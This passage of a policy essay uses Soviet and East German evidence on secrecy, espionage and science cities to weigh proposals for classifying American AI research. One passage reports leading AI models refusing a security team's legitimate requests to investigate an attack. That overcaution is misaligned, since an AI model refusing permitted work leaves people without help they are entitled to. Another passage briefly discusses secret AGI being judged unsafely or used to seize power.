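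The East German government chose what to steal, so the estimate could be too high or too low. If it sent spies after technology for industries in which it was also investing heavily, some of the estimated gain came from the investment. If it sent them to help struggling industries, the true gain from spying was larger than the estimate.

Most of the gain came from relatively few high-quality pieces of information, and it was largest in industries that were already close to the West German level. This fits Gustafson's view that a capable rival learns the most from foreign technology. It also suggests that a country could deny a rival much of the benefit by protecting a few important secrets, if it could identify them in advance.

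Spying also did harm at home. In an article that the website OODA Loop reposted, Meyersson said that more espionage was associated with significantly fewer East German patent applications. "It's not a strategy to become a world leader," he said. The historian Kristie Macrakis added that East Germany had copied the IBM 360, but that spying reached its limits in the late 1970s and 1980s, when the country turned to advanced computing and tried to make its own memory chips.

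On the question of relative slowing, the 13.3 per cent roughly measures what West German companies failed to keep from a determined neighbour that shared their language. The Soviet Union may have gained less from each stolen document, since its engineers had to translate it first. The estimate also already reflects the losses from East Germany's own secrecy, because any useful blueprint that the Stasi kept from the engineers who needed it did nothing for productivity.

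### Science cities, decades later

In *The Long-Run Effects of R&D Place-Based Policies*, Schweiger, Stepanov and Zacchia (2022) compared science cities in present-day Russia, the towns where the Soviet government had concentrated research, with places that had been similar when the government founded the science cities. The science cities are now more innovative and productive, and they have more highly skilled workers, who earn more.

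Military and strategic considerations, many of them specific to one site, largely determined which places the government chose, according to a 2020 version of the study by Schweiger and colleagues. The chosen places and their matches had also been developing in a similar way beforehand. This makes it less likely that the government simply picked places that would have prospered anyway. The advantage lasted through massive cuts in government support for research, and the 2022 version rules out differences in the use of public money as the explanation. Skilled people seem to have stayed and attracted others.

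This comparison is evidence about the lasting value of gathering scientists in one place. The government gave these towns money, talent and often secrecy together, so the comparison measures their combined effect a generation after the rules had loosened. It suggests that secrecy did not ruin the places where the state imposed it. We would learn more about secrecy by comparing the closed science cities with the open ones, although their budgets would also differ because the closed cities built bombs and the open ones often did not.

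### Records that could isolate compartmentalization

None of these studies isolates the effect of compartmentalization inside the Soviet Union. The studies of the war and of mathematics compare access across borders, and the mathematics was mostly unclassified. The East German study is about stolen foreign knowledge, and the study of science cities is about places. Measuring the effect of compartmentalization would require comparing Soviet teams that had similar staff, money and problems, but only some of which received certain secret Soviet reports.

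To measure how secrecy affected Soviet computing, an economist would need project files that show when each team started and finished and how well its machine worked. Published papers would be useless, because when a government classifies a field, its papers disappear from the journals even if the research speeds up.

The best opportunity for a statistical study may be in the files of VIMI, the agency for classified reports, because institutes often sent the requested documents late. If the delays depended on typists and copying machines rather than on the importance of the project, economists could treat them as nearly random. Suppose 100 factories received their documents after two months and finished their projects in 20 months on average, while 100 similar factories waited eight months and finished in 23. The extra six months of waiting would then have delayed the projects by three months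 on average.

Researchers could answer the same question in more detail with the ledgers of the first departments. Officials normally burned them, but institutes in the Baltic republics may have left some behind, as the Lithuanian KGB did.

Changes in the secrecy rules are less promising as evidence. One could compare institutes where many people held the lowest clearance with institutes where few did, before and after the KGB stopped most of its vetting for that clearance in 1988. But the KGB had judged this vetting useless, so ending it may have changed little, and the country's collapse within four years would make any effect hard to isolate. The Military-Industrial Commission's orders to cooperate are no better, because the commission chose projects it already considered important, and those projects also got more money.

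Even comparing late and punctual documents would miss part of the loss, because the comparison includes only factories that knew what to ask for. VIMI advertised only some of its reports. If its files show who requested the advertised reports and who requested the others, comparing the two groups would give some idea of how many readers a secret report lost because nobody thought to tell them about it.

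## What the Soviet evidence adds to the debate on classifying AI research

American companies and officials already keep some AI research secret. In *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, VandeHei (2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the government that they were making unexpectedly fast progress on mathematics that could help break encryption. The Trump administration asked the companies to pause this work, and some intelligence officials feared that China would steal it. It is unclear whether all the companies complied.

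On 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies restricted access to the findings and did not publish their methods. They cited the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, who thinks slowing legitimate research will not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries.

These are a few results in one field. The wider debate is about whether to classify AI research much more broadly, or to move it from companies into a closed government project.

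### The case for closing research

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known case for secrecy in his essay series *Situational Awareness* (2024). He argues that AI more capable than people will determine which countries are militarily strongest, and that China can easily steal it from companies that guard it like ordinary business software. He also thinks the leading country needs a margin of a year or two to make such AI safe, and that only a government can keep out another government's spies. In the essay *The Project*, he concludes that the American government will and should take charge, with the leading companies merging and a few hundred researchers moving to a secure location.

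In *Lock Down the Labs*, another of the essays, Aschenbrenner accepts that security slows research, but argues that America would be better off keeping 90 per cent of its speed as a national advantage than losing all of it to theft. At 90 per cent speed, a 24-month project takes 2.7 months longer, so an American company's lead grows only if security delays its Chinese rival by more than that. At 70 per cent speed, the rival's delay must exceed 10.3 months.

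The 10 per cent is Aschenbrenner's example, not a measurement. Among other things, he wants researchers to work in secure rooms, share little between groups, and get more than one person's approval before running any code. A researcher who starts ten experiments a day and waits 15 minutes for each approval would lose two and a half hours, though she could do other things in the meantime. *Implications of the AI Security Gap*, a post on the forum LessWrong, predicts that security strong enough to stop a foreign state would slow research "a lot". The Soviet record doesn't provide a percentage either. The Strela's engineers handed in their notebooks every night and still built a new kind of computer in under three years.

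Aschenbrenner probably exaggerates when he compares 90 per cent with zero. Soviet agencies met only about a third of the requests for Western technology each year, and East Germany remained well behind West Germany despite its spying. But AI may be easier to steal than a production line. A trained model is a file of numbers, called weights, and anyone with a copy and enough computers can run it. Aschenbrenner cites an indictment alleging that a Google engineer got AI code past the company's checks by pasting it into a notes app and saving it as PDFs.

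His historical example is American secrecy about graphite, which left the Germans working with heavy water. In the autumn of 1940 the physicist Enrico Fermi measured graphite and found it suitable, but Leo Szilard persuaded him, with great difficulty, not to publish. A few months later Walther Bothe in Germany got the measurement wrong and had no published figure to check it against.

Keeping Fermi's measurement from Bothe is good evidence that secrecy can slow a rival, but it worked because the rival lacked one measurement that few people knew. According to Aschenbrenner, thousands of people at the AI companies had access to the most important secrets in 2024. He thinks only dozens at each company need the details of any one breakthrough, so the rest could be denied access. However, somebody has to know in advance who those dozens are. Soviet officials got this wrong when they kept the tritium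 data from Igor Tamm's group, which needed it as much as Bothe needed Fermi's measurement.

Officials who invoke the Manhattan Project do not necessarily mean that AI research should be secret. In 2024 a congressional commission recommended "a Manhattan Project-like program" for advanced AI, and in 2025 Energy Secretary Chris Wright called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2". Gibbons (2026), who quotes both in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, thinks such analogies are misguiding policy. Wright's department runs the Genesis Mission, a programme to apply AI to science. The mission's director, Darío Gil, describes an "internet of science" that connects researchers with the country's best computers, according to SCSP's *America's Next Discovery Engine*.

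Some proposals are narrower than Aschenbrenner's. A 2025 commentary on the defence website War on the Rocks argues that companies cannot defend themselves against a determined state and that the riskiest models are already targets. It proposes that the state enforce secrecy for especially sensitive assets, such as model weights, and leave low-risk models unregulated. This narrower secrecy would be much less likely to cause the losses found in the Soviet Union, because researchers can discuss a method without a copy of the finished model.

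Even a closed project would need parts from outside. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), a study of how to secure a national effort, warns that China could have tampered with components in the existing supply chain, and that moving production to the United States would take years. Soviet computer designers also had trouble with parts, and keeping their reports secret did nothing to solve it.

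### The case against

Andy Konwinski, a co-founder of the software company Databricks, makes the argument that depends most on secrecy slowing those who practise it. MEXC's *Declining openness puts U.S. AI leadership at risk* (2025) reports a conference speech in which he said that open exchange between scientists produced the major advances in AI, and that the United States is losing its research lead to China because the top American companies have stifled that exchange. He is criticising secrecy that companies chose, so a government could ease or worsen the problem depending on whether it let them share results with one another.

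In its open letter of July 2026, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, Microsoft supports open-weight models, which anyone can download, by comparing them to open-source software, whose code anyone can study and change. Microsoft argues that open-source programs came to support most of the internet and gave American engineers a common base of knowledge. The company has a commercial interest in open-weight models because it rents out computers that can run them. The analogy is also imperfect, since a programmer can learn how software works by reading its source code, but can learn much less from a file of weights about how its makers trained the model.

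*Cut Research Funding, Weaken the Nation*, a letter published by the education company DeepLearning.AI, adds that openly shared research most benefits the country where it is done. Some of the Soviet evidence supports this. American physicists overlooked a radiation belt that Soviet journals had reported, even though English translations were available. Publishing may therefore give away less than a country fears.

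An article in The National Interest (2025) argues that the Manhattan Project's bomb resulted from decades of public funding and open science shared with close allies, and that the United States should develop AI in the same way. The Soviet bomb had similar origins, since Khariton and Zeldovich had worked from a paper published in Britain. Both projects became secret after open science had supplied many of the ideas, so they are weak evidence about how a field would do if it stayed closed for decades.

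Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, objects to secrecy on grounds of safety and power rather than speed. In *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* (2025), he predicts that companies will hide the first AI that matches the best people at every intellectual task. Only a few dozen people would then judge whether it was safe, and in their hurry they could easily be wrong, or they could use the AI to seize power. He also expects the Chinese government to find out anyway. He concludes that companies should tell the public what their systems can do and let outside scientists test them, while keeping the weights from terrorists.

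Two other writers explain why secrecy might speed research up. The philosopher Nick Bostrom writes in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017) that openness reduces duplicated work, but that companies may invest less if they cannot profit from their own ideas. He thinks the net effect of requiring openness would depend on the circumstances. Jordan considers an extreme case in *Securing AI Labs could actually make things worse*, in which anyone can steal any model. Hardly anyone would then pay to train one, so better security could bring advanced AI sooner. The Soviet case is a poor test of this argument because the state funded the institutes, which did not need to sell their discoveries.

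| Who | Does secrecy slow its keeper? | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Aschenbrenner | Yes, but he thinks it is worth it | American research on fission |
| Konwinski | Yes | Earlier open research on AI |
| Microsoft | Implied | Open-source software |
| The National Interest | Implied, in the long run | The Manhattan Project |
| Kokotajlo | The argument does not need it | The Manhattan Project |
| Bostrom | It depends | Economic theory |
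| Jordan | Not always | A thought experiment |

Aschenbrenner and Kokotajlo both mention Soviet spying, but neither discusses how secrecy affected Soviet research. Teller's comparison of nuclear weapons with computing is more relevant, though it is mainly a test of American policy.

### Soviet institutes and AI companies

Several companies are developing the most advanced AI and hide much of their work from one another, so some duplication is likely even without classification. If the government merged the companies, as Aschenbrenner expects, their researchers could read one another's results. A Soviet government order similarly made Lebedev's institute and its former rival work together on the M-20 computer. A classified project could therefore reduce secrecy among American researchers, unless it divided them into isolated groups, as Aschenbrenner also wants.

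Merging the companies would also leave fewer independent attempts. Bostrom points out that AI systems built from the same template could all contain the same flaw. Rival companies that keep their methods secret from one another are somewhat more likely to make different mistakes.

Researchers also carry ideas with them when they change jobs, which Bostrom considers an important way for ideas to spread. Aschenbrenner heard that the Chinese company ByteDance had tried to recruit nearly everyone named on the paper for Google's Gemini model. An engineer hired from a rival knows which approaches failed, something researchers seldom report in papers. Aschenbrenner wants the staff of a closed project to have less freedom to leave. That would protect secrets from China, but it would also stop American companies from learning from each other in this way.

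Vetting could keep good people out of a project. The Federation of American Scientists' *Protecting America's S&T Ecosystem* says that American research security rules already exclude talented people with connections abroad. The Soviet Union made exceptions for some of its best people, such as Khariton, but only because powerful officials wanted them. Bostrom adds that able young researchers like to publish because it builds their reputation, so some may refuse to join a project where they can't.

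AI companies can read foreign research far more easily than most Soviet scientists could. In May 2024 the Chinese company DeepSeek published a method that cut one kind of memory a model needs while running by 93.3 per cent. Talisman notes in *When the Commons Disappears* that the paper was detailed enough for other laboratories to use the method. An American company can use such ideas without publishing anything in return, and it could still do so if its own work were classified, provided its staff could still read and discuss what others publish.

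One reason not to apply the Soviet experience directly to the American AI companies is that they are ahead, as Soviet computer designers seldom were. Secrecy could therefore benefit their competitive position more, even if it slows their own progress.

Customers make an even bigger difference. The Soviet government built seven Strelas and hid them from most people who could have used them, while AI companies sell access to their models but keep the weights private. That revenue pays for the next model, and customers also report faults they find. A project that served only the military would lose much of this money and feedback, although Aschenbrenner expects civilian products to follow once the most dangerous period has passed.

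Selling access to a model also helps rivals, who can train their own models on the answers of a better one, a technique called distillation. Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, told a Senate committee in April 2026 that there was strong evidence of Chinese companies doing this to American models. Keeping the research papers secret would not stop them. The American companies would have to detect the copying or restrict who can use their models, and they would lose customers if they restricted access.

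Finally, a company's secrecy binds its own staff and business partners, whereas a state can silence a whole field. When Glavlit and a ministry blocked Maiorov's computing textbook, students everywhere went without it. A university can still discover and publish a method that OpenAI withholds, but it might have to stay silent if the government classified the method.

The American rules are already partly secret. The White House finished a voluntary framework for testing new models in August 2026 but would not disclose its contents or who had seen it (Constantin, 2026, *The White House says its AI framework is done*). In October outsiders still did not know which models it covered (Conner, 2026, *The Many Open Questions*). Soviet authors avoided more than they needed to because the censors' lists were secret, and small AI developers might do the same. The largest companies have less reason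 to, because officials invited them to the White House to review the framework.

### The closed companies are ahead

The strongest AI models come from American companies that withhold their weights and many of their methods. The best open-weight models are Chinese and trail by some months. If secrecy always slowed developers enough to make them lose a race, we would expect the open-weight models to be ahead.

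The gap between Chinese and American AI is fairly small. Cain (2026), in *China has subverted the AI race*, reports that the Beijing company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 in July 2026, about five weeks after Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5. Independent evaluators ranked Kimi K3 third on a leading index of capability, behind two American systems. Cain says China builds AI that is "almost as good" and gives it away, while America rents out its models and restricts how customers use them.

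This can matter more to a customer than a few months' lead. After AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, its security team tried to use the most advanced American models to investigate. The models refused some requests, apparently because investigating an attack looked too much like carrying one out. The team then downloaded a Chinese model, GLM-5.2, and ran it on its own machines.

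The American lead does not show that secrecy helped, either. The leading American companies have more computing power and money, which would probably put them ahead under almost any publication policy. Their lead may also explain their secrecy, since a company with the best model has more reason to keep its work secret, while one that is behind may release its weights to attract users. The closed companies also built on research that others had published. Aschenbrenner notes that until about 2022 nearly everything was public, including the basic method for training large language models.

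In 2024 he predicted that a few American companies would pull far ahead now that they had stopped publishing, unless their secrets leaked. Two years later they are only months ahead. He would probably argue that theft could explain this, but so could distillation, or Chinese researchers finding the same methods independently. Tighter security would help against theft, but much less against independent discovery.

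A company that changed its policy would be a better test of secrecy's effects than the gap between countries. Talisman describes how Meta, which used to champion open research, has moved towards a more closed approach. But Meta also changed its research leadership around the same time, and its former chief AI scientist, Yann LeCun, left in November 2025. If Meta's models improve or fall behind, it will be hard to tell whether secrecy or the new management was responsible.

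For the same reason, the success of closed companies is weak evidence about the effects of broad classification. These companies combine secrecy with rich customers, staff who can change jobs, and free access to other people's papers. Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) argues that the United States needs both open and closed models. Keeping both would preserve some of the outside research that closed companies use, whereas a law classifying the whole field would not.

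### Speed, theft and safety

A government may want secrecy even if it slows research, and sometimes because it slows research. When officials asked companies to pause their work on encryption, they wanted to slow progress, at least until people had moved to safer systems. Evidence that secrecy slows a country's own research is therefore not an argument against such a pause. Goldwasser's objection is stronger, because a pause that only Americans observe leaves other countries free to find the same weaknesses.

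Many AI researchers also want the ability to slow down. In July 2026 over 1,300 employees of leading AI companies asked the American government to build the capacity to "pace" the automation of AI research through international coordination, according to the Institute for Progress, a think tank. Secrecy would be an awkward way to do this, because countries that agree to slow down together have to check that the others are keeping the agreement, and that is harder if they all classify their research.

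Bostrom gives a safety argument for less openness. A developer with a working system might need six more months to build a way of controlling it. It can take that time if it has a 12-month lead, but if its lead is only two months, a less careful rival may overtake it. Openness shortens leads by giving everyone the same methods. Kokotajlo used to oppose openness for a similar reason, but changed his mind because he now expects rivals to race as hard as they can anyway. If he is right, secrecy would give developers little extra time for safety work and would keep outside scientists from finding mistakes.

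The Soviet evidence supports part of his worry, since secrecy kept the doctors treating anthrax patients in Sverdlovsk from learning the source of the outbreak. But the physicists in the hydrogen bomb programme checked one another's calculations well. A secret project can therefore have good internal criticism, but its leaders have to arrange it and listen to it.

*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) proposes rules that might have spared the Soviet physicists unwanted work on the larger Layer Cake bomb. Technical staff as well as leaders could trigger an emergency pause, and employees would have formal ways to dissent and protection if they reported dangers. These rules would matter more in an AI project than they would have for the Layer Cake, where continuing mainly took up the physicists' time.
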